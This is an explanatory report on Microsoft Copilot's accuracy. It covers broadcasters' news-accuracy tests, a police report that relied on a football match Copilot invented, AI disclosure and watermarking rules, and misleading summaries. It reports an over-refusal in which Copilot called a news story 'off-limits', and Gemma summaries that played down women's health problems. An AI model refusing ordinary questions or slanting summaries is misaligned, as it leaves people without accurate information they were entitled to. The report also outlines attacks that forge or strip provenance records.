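If the page gave the date of death, as Copilot's second statement suggests, a groundedness check should pass that statement and flag the first. Microsoft's correction option might then change the first to "Francis was pope until his death in April 2025." That would be true and grounded, but it wouldn't answer the question. The rewriting model could name Leo only if his name appeared in the source.

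A groundedness check would probably have missed the error in an answer that Copilot gave the BBC. When asked whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot replied in part that "A vaccine trial is underway in Oxford". Its source was a BBC article from 2006. If the article reported a trial in progress, Copilot's sentence matches its source but is almost 20 years out of date. The outdated SuperWidget document illustrates the same problem, but here a real assistant was answering a question about a health risk. Adding "in 2006" would have made the sentence true but still of little use to someone worried about bird flu in 2025.

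When the Czech broadcaster ČRo asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, which strictly supports only the claim that Vondra said this. But interviews print a speaker's words as ordinary sentences, so software that compared the answer with the page would find nearly the same sentence and might well pass the answer. A reader would take a politician's opinion for an established fact.

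ČRo also asked what China exports. Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but gave only one of them. Of the four answers, this is the one where a groundedness check would help least, because it has no wrong sentences. An answer can leave out one side even when every sentence is grounded, and experiments on slanted summaries exploit the same gap.

Readers could open the source and discover the other view, but few do. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a survey by the Reuters Institute, a research centre for journalism, in which only 4% of people always or often clicked from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Journalists in the EBU study also reported that checking a single answer could take them several hours.

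### The earlier round and later tests

The BBC had tested the same four assistants on its own in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* that 51% of the answers had significant issues. Gemini had the highest rate, at more than 60%, followed by Copilot, ChatGPT and then Perplexity, at just above 40%. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that none of the four was much better or worse than the others, but this seems to understate the gap of about 20 percentage points between Gemini and Perplexity.

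Only the BBC's own answers allow a comparison between the rounds. Across the four assistants, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Copilot's rate of sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, the steepest drop of any assistant. Copilot also improved on accuracy and on separating opinion from fact, but its rate of context problems stayed at about 24%. This pattern is consistent with Microsoft having worked on groundedness and neglected completeness, but there is no public evidence of what it changed.

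The comparison is rough. The BBC graded 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, so probably only about 60 in the second round came from Copilot, and 10% of 60 is six answers. The BBC also tested the paid Copilot Pro in the first round and the free version in the second. An improvement would normally be more impressive from the free version, but the second set of questions was probably easier. The organisers had to choose them further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which are harder for assistants to answer questions about.

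The EBU and the BBC do not appear to have published a repeat in 2026. The closest test of Copilot concerns the US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers research by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October, Copilot gave wrong or outdated information on one in four questions about how to vote. The average was 13.9%, and ChatGPT's rate was one in ten. These figures can't show whether Copilot has improved since 2025, because the questions and grading were different. They suggest that outdated information is still a problem, and someone given the wrong registration deadline could miss it and be unable to vote.

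In a second 2026 test, run by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Copilot repeated a baseless accusation against a candidate in Texas. The accusation came from a video that had probably been altered with AI, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. Once fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, Copilot described the claim as fabricated. Microsoft said the situation had been changing quickly and reliable data had been lacking.

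That explains why Copilot couldn't debunk the claim, but not why it repeated it. It could have answered that nobody had confirmed the accusation. The EBU found that all four assistants were reluctant to admit ignorance, declining to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. Declining also has drawbacks. In one of those 17 cases, Copilot told NRK that a major Norwegian story, about a doctor accused of abusing patients, was "off-limits".

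### How far to trust the figures

The graders worked for the publishers whose material the assistants were using. Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers, and the EBU used the results to call for action by regulators. One participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, belongs to a group of media organisations that are suing OpenAI. Some of the criticism looks strict. Radio-Canada objected when Copilot, relying only on material from the football body FIFA, called the 2026 World Cup a "historic event for global football", though this would harm few readers.

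The organisers took reasonable precautions. They gave the journalists written definitions and examples, and each broadcaster's project team checked every significant issue for evidence. They don't describe a similar check on answers that a journalist had passed, so some errors may have been missed. The organisers also hid the assistants' names, so a journalist who disliked AI assistants in general would have marked them all down. This makes the comparison between Copilot and Gemini more trustworthy than the absolute figure of 37%, though some journalists may still have recognised Copilot by its short answers.

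Of the grading criteria, context depends most on judgement. The share of answers with significant context issues ranged from 4% at one broadcaster to 24% at another. Differences between languages or between editors may explain some of this range. Copilot's poor result is still fairly convincing, because its rate was about twice that of the other three assistants under the same graders, and broadcasters in several countries made the same complaint.

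The study also has no comparable grades for search results or news bulletins, so it can't show whether someone would be better informed without Copilot. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test, developed by NPR with NewsGuard, in which popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were better than search engines at not spreading them. Someone who switches from chatbots to a search engine may therefore avoid some errors but encounter others.

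The results cover only news questions and the free consumer assistants of mid-2025. They are weak evidence about Microsoft 365 Copilot, which draws on an organisation's own files. By 16 October 2025, before the EBU published the results, Copilot's default setting had changed to one called Quick Response. The 37% figure is therefore evidence of how Copilot's answers went wrong in 2025, but it is a poor guide to the current error rate.

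### Microsoft's response

Microsoft does not appear to have responded publicly to the EBU's findings about Copilot. In response to the election research, Microsoft spokesperson Jessica Dash told NPR that the company had improved how Copilot answers election questions and was continuing to test and refine the answers, but she gave no error rates.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Microsoft did not publish a policy before the midterms on how its chatbot should answer election questions. If Microsoft's rules for the 2024 elections still apply, Copilot should have referred voters elsewhere or declined when it could not answer reliably, but in October 2026 it often did neither.

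The EBU asked AI companies to publish their own results regularly, for each language and market. Microsoft already tests its products for groundedness before release, so it could do this for Copilot without waiting for journalists to grade answers by hand. It would need a separate measure for context, where Copilot did worst.

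## A police report that relied on a football match Copilot invented

Unlike the broadcasters' journalists, who were looking for errors, staff at West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, passed on an answer from Copilot without checking it in the autumn of 2025. The force was preparing for a Europa League football match on 6 November between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and it recommended that no Maccabi supporters attend. It later justified this advice in a report that mentioned an earlier Maccabi match in the UK that never took place.

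### How the match got into the report

The fullest public account of how staff used Copilot is a letter to Members of Parliament from the chief constable at the time, Craig Guildford (2026). On 5 September the force's Intelligence Manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the result that day to the silver commander, who plans an operation's tactics. The silver commander noted it in his plan. On 17 September the Intelligence Manager repeated the result at the first meeting of the gold group, which sets the strategy. The result then appeared in a report dated 23 October for Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds.

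The report placed the match at West Ham United on 9 November 2023, in the group stage of the Europa Conference League. The exact date and competition made it seem that someone had looked the match up. The Intelligence Manager's question and Copilot's answer are not public. It is also unclear whether the manager used the consumer version of Copilot or Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The dates don't fit the impression, often given in news coverage, that the false match led to the ban. Sir Andy Cooke (2026), head of the inspectorate for police forces in England and Wales, set out the order of events in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. The advisory group decided on the ban on 16 October, after a spoken briefing that did not include the match. The written report came a week later, when the group met again after public criticism.

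The invented match probably did little to persuade the police either. They had the Copilot result from early September but kept planning to admit away fans. They changed their minds after reading official Dutch reports and holding a video call with Dutch police on 1 October about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. But Cooke thought the report's errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

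Copilot's output about Amsterdam may have done more damage than the invented match. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, found that some of the force's key claims about the disorder there also came from a Copilot query. The gold commander's letter to the advisory group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban, already included some information from an AI search. The MPs relied partly on confidential evidence and did not identify which claims came from Copilot.

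### Eight inaccuracies

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report:

| What the police reported | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch police gave the number as 1,200 |
| Over 200 Maccabi fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
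| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
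| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The West Ham match is the only one of the eight that the public record firmly ties to Copilot. People also made errors, so the report could still have been badly wrong without any AI. Guildford told MPs that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption", and the Dutch police told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris.

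All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder there sound worse than it was or put more of the blame on the visiting Maccabi fans. Cooke attributed this slant to confirmation bias about how the fans would behave. He found no evidence that antisemitism or malign intent had influenced any officer.

### Two denials and a correction

Guildford first answered MPs' questions about the match on 1 December 2025. According to Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026), he admitted that the reference was wrong and blamed "social media scraping". When an MP asked whether the reference had come from an AI search, he replied, "No, not at all."

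On 6 January Guildford went further and told the committee, "We do not use AI." He said an officer had found nothing relevant in the system football officers use to share intelligence on past matches, and had then searched Google. When the chair asked whether that meant Google's AI function, Guildford answered that he had been told it was just a Google search.

He learned about Copilot three days later, while the force was preparing its response to the inspectorate, and wrote to the committee to correct his evidence and apologise. His letter and Cooke's findings became public on 14 January. Cooke wrote that Guildford had told inspectors the force used no AI for the report, while another interviewee had told them the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

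In *2026 Statement on the Chair of West Midlands Police*, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood (2026) counted the chief constable's denial among the force's misleading communications and said she had no confidence in him. Guildford announced his retirement two days later, and on 19 January the police watchdog confirmed that it would investigate, as reported in The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*.

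His temporary successor, Scott Green, suspended the force's use of Copilot and promised training, according to The Jewish Chronicle. Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) confirmed that the suspension was still in place in early March.

In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating Guildford, along with a senior officer and a staff member, for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC stressed that the allegations may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. It also said that the report of 24 October underpinned the ban, which is hard to reconcile with Cooke's dates unless it meant the decision to keep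 the ban in place.

The IOPC does not appear to have announced an outcome since. In late November, Gardner reported in *Israeli fans set to attend Bournemouth clash after Maccabi Tel-Aviv supporter ban controversy* that police in Dorset planned to admit supporters of another Israeli club in January and had promised to verify all intelligence before acting on it.

### Could a groundedness filter have caught it?

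Microsoft told Gizmodo that it could not reproduce the error and had asked the police for more information. Its spokesperson added that Copilot combines several web sources into one answer with links, informs users that they are dealing with an AI system, and "encourages them to review the sources".

Microsoft could not reproduce the error, but this is weak evidence about what happened in September. Copilot can give different answers to the same question, and Microsoft had changed its default setting in the four months since. By January, many news stories online explained that the match had never happened, so a new search would have found the correction. Microsoft also may not have known what the Intelligence Manager asked.

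Whether a groundedness filter would have helped depends on where Copilot got the match:

- Copilot may have searched the web and combined details from different pages into a match that none of them mentioned. A filter would have had a fair chance here, although at the recall that Shelf measured it would miss about two such claims in three.
- It may have answered from the model's training without searching. In its note on the consumer version, Microsoft explains that Copilot uses search results "if appropriate". Without a search, a filter would have had nothing to check the answer against.
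- A web page may have contained the false match. The answer would then have been grounded, and a filter should have passed it.

The interviewee's word "hallucination" suggests one of the first two, but nobody has published the evidence that would settle it. The police could not have switched on the Azure detection service inside Copilot, because it is for developers building their own applications. If the Intelligence Manager was using Microsoft 365 Copilot, which checks its own responses, some check had already failed.

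A groundedness check on the force's own report would have helped more. Software could have compared the finished text with the official Dutch reports, translated if necessary, and would probably have flagged the claims about the river and the injured officers, whether a person or Copilot had written them. The force had already reviewed the Dutch reports, so a careful colleague could have made the same comparison without software.

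### The check that staff didn't make

Anyone could have checked the West Ham claim in a few minutes by looking at the club's past fixtures. The police had at least four chances to do so: before the Intelligence Manager sent the email, when the silver commander wrote his plan, at the gold meeting, and when the force wrote the report. If Guildford's account is right, the football officer's search of the police system also found nothing relevant, which was a good reason to look again.

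The force's dedicated intelligence structure might have caught the error, but Cooke found that some of the material in the report had not gone through it, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had not been involved in preparing the report.

A notice inside Copilot is supposed to prompt this kind of check. If the notice and links that Microsoft describes were on the screen on 5 September, they did not prevent the error. It isn't known whether the Intelligence Manager opened any links. A standing reminder to review the sources is easy to ignore because it appears with correct answers as well as false ones. It could only have worked on the first of the four occasions, since the others involved reading an email, a plan or a report.

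A Transparency Note informs the organisation rather than the user, but the force already seems to have known that it needed rules. The Jewish Chronicle obtained minutes of an ethics panel that questioned the force about Copilot on 17 September, the day of the gold meeting. Assistant chief constable Matt Welsted told the panel that the force had already written a policy on who could use Copilot and for what. Training was still being planned, and he warned that training every officer would be expensive.

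The MPs later saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, though they did not explain which rule it broke. The force probably had a policy that at least one member of staff didn't know about or didn't follow. Another document from Microsoft would not have fixed that, but training might have if it had included an example of a convincing but invented fact.

### Why the disclosure didn't reach the report's readers

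The Intelligence Manager presumably knew that Copilot was an AI system, so AI disclosure in Microsoft's usual sense served no further purpose. The advisory group, some of the force's own leaders and, later, Parliament did not know that Copilot had been used.

They received an email, a plan, spoken briefings and a report, without seeing Copilot's window. A sentence copied into an email can easily lose the notice and links that surrounded it. It is not public whether the email of 5 September named Copilot. If it did, that information was lost at a later step. The Standard's disclosure goal, at least in its 2022 wording, would not have helped, because it does not require labels on text. Even if Microsoft had attached a label to every answer, it could have been dropped when someone retyped the answer or read it aloud at a meeting.

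Only the police could have passed the information on. They could have added a line to the plan like "West Ham match: from Copilot, 5 September, not confirmed", and kept it there until somebody confirmed the match. This might not have changed the advisory group's mind, since the MPs found that the group did too little to challenge what the police told it. But the group's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight" placed on it. An officer who had to send the chair a line marked "not confirmed" would probably have checked it first or removed it.

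Parliament's case is different because MPs asked directly whether the force had used AI and twice got a false answer. The committee concluded that Guildford had not misled it intentionally, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January. It understood that others in the force knew by then, and criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He was much like the sincere company spokesperson in Evans and colleagues' example. Guildford did not deceive the MPs on the traditional definition, but they were misinformed about the report for about six weeks.

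The truth came out because inspectors were interviewing staff and the force had to prepare a response. Without that inquiry, the explanation about Google might well have gone uncorrected.

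## Telling people that AI is involved

Readers of West Midlands Police's report never saw the notice in Copilot's window, because such notices aren't copied with the text. Microsoft and its customers disclose AI use in other ways for voices, pictures and emails. These disclosures reach different people and get lost in different ways.

### The notice in a chat window

In Copilot for organisations, the notice is a line at the bottom of each chat. Microsoft introduced it with the wording "AI-generated content may be incorrect" while removing several overlapping disclaimers. The wording tells users that the text comes from AI and may be wrong.

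On 31 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that the notice in Copilot Chat would be off by default, though organisations could switch it on. Some users had found it too distracting and others too subtle. On 3 November, Microsoft (2025) announced that the notice would always be visible, and that administrators could make it bold and link it to their own AI policy. Microsoft called this a clarification, although it contradicted the first announcement.

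Topedia's *Extend the AI disclaimer in Copilot Chat with an internal AI policy* quotes the description of the new setting, which matches the October plan instead. According to that description, users see no disclaimer unless an administrator enables the setting. An administrator can check what employees see by looking at an employee's screen.

Microsoft's guidance for interface designers requires an approved disclaimer on all AI-generated content and requires AI to look different from human users. Reviewers score each design from 0 to 3 on several criteria. A design with no disclaimer scores 0 on preventing overreliance, and a 0 or 1 on that criterion is an automatic fail, so the October plan would apparently have failed Microsoft's own review. But a design that shows the disclaimer on "most" AI outputs can score 2 and pass, which is looser than the written rule.

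Only the person using the chat sees this notice, and someone who uses Copilot every day may stop noticing it.

### Synthetic voices

People who hear a synthetic voice on the phone have no screen to look at, so they depend on the company that built the service to tell them. Microsoft's design guidance for customers with custom voices suggests introducing the voice as synthetic at the start, aloud if necessary, and putting a written disclosure beside any audio player.

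Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct sets rules for synthetic voices that customers must follow. Customers who let members of the public create a voice from their own speech can't accept existing recordings, and must have each speaker read a script generated for the occasion. The speaker also records a consent statement, so that Microsoft can check that the same person recorded both. Speakers can withdraw their voice at any time.

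These safeguards mainly protect the person whose voice the system copies. Listeners also need to know that the voice is synthetic, and they can easily miss a spoken introduction if they join a call late or hear only a clip from the middle of a recording.

Microsoft doesn't let customers simulate the voice of a politician or government official, even if that person agrees and listeners are told the voice is synthetic. Microsoft doesn't give its reason, but a convincing clip of a minister could do a lot of harm if someone cut the disclosure from the start.

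### Images, video and audio

Microsoft uses the word "watermark" both for marks that people can see or hear and for hidden signals that only software can detect. In Microsoft 365, visible and audible watermarks are off by default. Users can turn them on for images, and administrators can turn them on for video and audio through a setting that Microsoft's *New policy to add watermarks to content generated or altered* (2026) announced in January for mid-April. The equivalent setting for personal accounts is also off by default.

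When the setting is on, a video shows the words "AI-Generated" or the Copilot icon in one corner throughout. An audio file begins or ends with the spoken sentence "This audio is generated by AI". Anyone can crop out the corner or trim off the sentence. Viewers who don't recognise the icon also won't know from it that AI was involved.

Microsoft says it adds provenance metadata to the file whether or not these marks are on. The metadata can include the AI model, the application and the date. In May 2026, however, Microsoft's *Add watermarks to content generated or altered by using AI* noted that only images were getting this metadata so far, and gave no date for video and audio. An organisation that left the setting off at that time could have made a realistic AI video with no visible mark and no metadata. By September, Microsoft was telling users that images, video and audio all had the metadata.

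The metadata follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that Microsoft co-founded. The software that makes a file attaches a record of where it came from and signs the record cryptographically, so any later change to the record invalidates the signature. People see the record only if their software or website displays it. Screenshots don't include it, and some websites remove it.

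Microsoft pairs the metadata with watermarks because a hidden watermark is part of the picture or sound itself and can survive when the metadata doesn't. The watermark can also contain a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the metadata. In its 2026 report, Microsoft describes scaling up its "readiness" to mark content across relevant products, which does not mean that every product already does so.

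### Sixty possible results

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) examines how well these methods work together. A Microsoft team with expertise in security, policy, human-computer interaction and other fields carried out the study over several months in 2025. Besides signed metadata and hidden watermarks, the team considered fingerprints, which are short codes that software computes from files and compares with a database. A fingerprint is designed to stay the same after small edits to the file.

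The core of the study was a list of what a checking tool could find after a file had gone through various edits and attacks. The team assumed that someone had generated and signed the file in a secure data centre, using all three methods. The metadata check has three possible results, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each. Of the 75 combinations, the team identified 60 as possible.

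Only 20 of the 60 gave high confidence that the file was the one originally signed and that its record was unchanged. All 20 come down to two situations:

- The signed record is still attached, its signature is valid, and the file matches it exactly.
- A watermark leads to a stored copy of the record, and the file matches that copy exactly.

The watermark helps when a website removes the record but leaves the picture unchanged. If the website also compresses the picture, the exact match fails and the result drops to low confidence. Websites routinely compress pictures, so the pairing probably works for fewer files than it might seem to.

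Some combinations are much more common than others, so 20 out of 60 isn't a success rate. Young and colleagues expect that most files will contain nothing to find until more companies adopt the standard. They also conclude that fingerprints can't give high confidence but can help investigators who review possible matches by hand.

### Making real pictures look fake

The study also describes "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. In one, the attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph, such as erasing a small object in the background. The tool correctly records that AI changed the picture. If a website then reduces this record to an "AI-generated" label, it discredits a real photograph.

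In the opposite attack, the attacker removes an AI image's record and watermark, takes a screen capture of it, and uses a stolen certificate to sign the capture with a claim that it came from a camera. A checking tool catches this only if someone has reported the theft and the tool's list of trusted signers is up to date.

Ordinary cameras are also a weak point, because someone who controls a device that works offline can tamper with the record before it is signed. Young and colleagues therefore think that trustworthy records of real events will need secure hardware inside the camera.

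Their main advice is to show the public only high-confidence results, and to show where in a picture the edits are. A viewer of the photograph above could then see that AI had changed one corner and judge whether it mattered. But many files would come with no information at all. As records become common, people may start to distrust real pictures that lack them, including footage of human rights abuses filmed by witnesses whose cameras don't attach records.

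The study makes C2PA metadata the test of high confidence, and Microsoft has an interest in that standard. The study reports enough weaknesses that it doesn't read as promotion, but it didn't test how people understand the labels. The Decoder noted that it was unclear whether Microsoft would follow its own recommendations.

The study partly supports leaving visible marks off, because novices can remove them and forgers can add them to real pictures. But most people who make a training video with Microsoft 365 are not forgers, and a visible mark would work well enough for their coworkers. Young and colleagues accept that such marks are useful where nobody is trying to deceive.

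### Text sent in someone's name

Text is harder to label than pictures. Signed metadata works in files such as Office documents and PDFs, but it is lost when someone pastes a paragraph into a message. Software can also watermark text, but according to Young and colleagues, all such methods are vulnerable to paraphrasing and work less well on short passages, such as many emails.

Copilot Cowork, the agent that sends emails for its user, therefore relies on words the recipient can read. Microsoft's 2026 report describes an attribution line that indicates AI assistance, "ensuring recipients know" that the content is AI-produced. "Ensuring" is too strong, because the first recipient may see the line, but it is lost if that person copies two sentences into a new message or if the user sends Cowork's draft from an ordinary email window.

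The line also omits whether the sender read the message, which many recipients would want to know. Cowork's approval prompt doesn't settle this, because users can switch it off for the rest of a conversation. According to Microsoft's 2026 report, Cowork also doesn't need to ask for approval when the user gave permission in the original instructions.

An email marked as AI-assisted could therefore be one that a manager wrote and Cowork tidied up, or one that the manager has never seen. A recipient who takes it as the manager's considered view would be right only in the first case. A line such as "Sent by Copilot on Anna's instructions; Anna has not reviewed this message" would be more informative, though few people would want to send it.

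### What customers must promise

The Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct (April 2025 version) makes disclosure a condition of using Microsoft's AI services. Customers must disclose AI-generated output, decisions and actions so that users "are not likely to be deceived or duped" into thinking that they are dealing with a real person or that generated content is authentic. Customers must also prevent their users from deceiving others in this way.

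The code covers "output" of any kind, so it is broader than goal T3 in the 2022 Standard, which did not require labels on text. Compliance also depends on what people are likely to believe, so a customer with a notice in tiny grey type could be in breach if users still took the chatbot for a person.

Other clauses deal with deception more directly. Customers may not use the services "to deceive or intentionally misinform", for example through false advertising, or use subliminal techniques to manipulate people. It isn't clear whether the clause's condition "in a way that causes harm" applies to all deception or only to the subliminal techniques. Customers also may not exploit someone's age, disability or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This rule covers a system's effect as well as its purpose, so a customer could break it unintentionally.

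The ban on deceptive content is narrower, applying only to content that is "intentionally deceptive" and likely to harm the public interest, for example on health or elections. A chatbot that repeats an outdated medical page would probably not break this ban, because nobody intended to deceive. Customers also must not use the services to remove provenance records or to mislead others about whether Microsoft's AI made something.

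Microsoft can, at its sole discretion, cut off a customer who breaks the code. Anyone who suspects a breach can report it, but the users best placed to report a hidden chatbot don't know they are talking to one.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, disclosure is now a legal duty. Article 50 of the AI Act separates providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them in their work. Microsoft is the provider of Copilot, and a newspaper that publishes a Copilot image is a deployer. The main duties are:

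| Situation | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| People interact directly with an AI system | Provider | Make sure they are informed | It is obvious that the system is AI |
| A system generates audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect it | The system only helps with standard editing |
| Someone uses AI to make a deepfake | Deployer | Disclose that the content is artificial | A lighter duty for evident art, satire and fiction |
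| Someone publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated it | A person reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility |

Like T3, the Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but it also specifies that this must be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The duty to mark output applies only as far as technically feasible, a limit that matters most for text. Young and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

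These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, had confirmed the date in June. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, appears to have given generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output.

The Act doesn't prescribe a marking method, so the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content on 10 June. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's summary, the code asks providers for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata. Microsoft's researchers had recommended a similar approach in January. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states,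 judged the code adequate. The code has separate sections for providers and deployers, and organisations sign whichever applies to them.

Microsoft signed the EU's transparency code for AI-generated content in July. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of that month, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. By signing, a company signals that it intends to use the code to comply with the law. In return, the European Commission says, enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to the code.

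The law divides responsibility much as Microsoft 365 does. Microsoft always adds hidden metadata, at least according to its September description. The visible mark is optional because the duty to label a deepfake for human viewers falls on the user. An employee who makes a realistic video of a colleague with the visible mark off has to add a label separately.

Cowork's attribution line goes beyond what Article 50 requires. An ordinary business email isn't published to inform the public, so the sender has no duty under the article to tell the recipient that AI wrote it.

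### What labels do to readers

All these rules assume that people are better able to judge a message if they know that AI made it. Experiments give this assumption only limited support.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave a third group no label. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift. The labels also didn't affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of the participants who got a label, 94.6% believed it, so the results were not due to people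 overlooking the labels.

The word "expert" may have made the AI label more flattering than a plain one would be. The arguments were also not designed to deceive, so the study doesn't directly measure how a label changes the effect of deceptive ones. It does show that people can be persuaded just as much when they know an argument comes from an AI.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. The AI label may have mattered here and not in the policy experiment because a headline gives readers little to judge by except its source, while an argument gives them reasons.

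But the label made readers more sceptical of true headlines as well as false ones, without making them better at telling which to doubt. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to readers assuming that AI had written the labelled headlines with no human supervision, which would be false if an editor had checked them.

Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in whoever discloses it. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments on people and organisations that disclosed using AI, including professors, managers, analysts and investment funds. Participants consistently trusted them less than those who did not disclose. In one experiment, students' trust in a professor who had used AI for grading fell by about 16%. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology, and it held whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

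AI use damaged trust more when someone else exposed it than when the user disclosed it. That is a reason to disclose if discovery is likely, but a Cowork user who pastes the text into an ordinary email is unlikely to be caught. People who disclose their AI use are therefore trusted less than those who use it without saying so. This makes Microsoft's defaults more important, because few people will look for a setting that makes others trust them less, and an automatic label would at least spare them that decision.

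### The speaker and the subject

If Cowork emails a customer a price from last year's list, the customer can learn from the attribution line that a salesperson didn't write the email, but not that the price is out of date. The policy experiment suggests that knowing about the AI may not make the customer doubt the price.

Disclosure can give the customer a reason to check the email, and some customers will, especially if the notice also warns that the content may be wrong. But the customer still has to check the price to find the error, and the label doesn't indicate which of the email's figures to look up. A note that the price came from last year's list would help much more, even if it didn't mention AI.

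It still matters to correct people's beliefs about who is speaking, because those beliefs affect whether they confide in a friend or give weight to a doctor's opinion. A lonely person who believes that a chatbot is human has been deceived about the most important fact in the conversation, even if everything the chatbot says is true. Disclosure is the right remedy for this kind of deception, and a groundedness check would not help.

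Recordings are a harder case because people treat them as evidence. If a video shows a candidate taking a bribe, an "AI-generated" label gives viewers a strong reason to doubt that it happened. This is a good argument for putting more effort into labelling video than text, as both Microsoft and the EU do.

Even for recordings, a record of origin covers only how someone made the file. Young and colleagues stress that valid provenance doesn't prove that content is true. A photographer could photograph an empty hall an hour before a rally and post the picture as if it showed the turnout. The camera's signature would be valid, and a label saying that no AI was involved would be correct.

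## Answers that match their sources and still mislead

A summary can mislead even when every detail is correct. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to summarise a report on a small drug trial, which reads: "Forty patients took the drug. Twelve improved. Nine dropped out because of side effects." The assistant answers, "Twelve patients improved," leaving out how many took the drug and how many dropped out because of side effects.

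Microsoft's detector flags claims that the source contradicts or leaves open. Here is how it should treat some sentences that might appear in a summary of this trial:

| Sentence in the summary | What the report does | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Forty patients took the drug. | Supports it | No |
| Twelve patients improved. | Supports it | No |
| Most patients improved. | Contradicts it | Yes |
| Nobody had side effects. | Contradicts it | Yes |
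| The drug works better than a placebo. | Leaves it open | Yes |

A summary made up of the first two sentences passes. The detector checks only what the answer says, so it doesn't flag the omission of the nine dropouts. The correction option doesn't add them either, because it rewrites only flagged text. Microsoft's 1–5 evaluator may deduct a point for the missing detail, but a 4 still passes.

Software could find the omission by running the comparison in reverse, checking whether the summary covers each sentence of the report. But it would also list every other missing detail, and summaries are supposed to leave out details. Somebody has to decide which omissions matter, such as the side effects but not the name of the hospital.

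An answer can stay close to its source and still mislead in three main ways. It can omit relevant information, state a limited finding too broadly, or faithfully repeat a biased or planted source.

### Omission and emphasis

The clearest evidence on omission comes from social care. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people in London and made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped. Four language models then summarised both versions. The versions were otherwise the same, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

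A small 2024 version of Google's Gemma played down women's health problems in its summaries. In one pair based on the same record, the man went into hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had a fall and "subsequent health complications". In another pair with the same diagnoses, the man had a "complex medical history" and the woman a "medical history".

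A groundedness check should pass all four summaries, because delirium and a chest infection are health complications. Rickman also searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses across all the models and settings, so the differences came mainly from what Gemma left out. Care managers use such notes to decide who gets help and how soon. The study didn't test their decisions, but a manager who saw only the woman's summary couldn't tell what was missing. Meta's Llama 3 summaries showed no significant differences between men and women in topics or wording, so the problem is avoidable.

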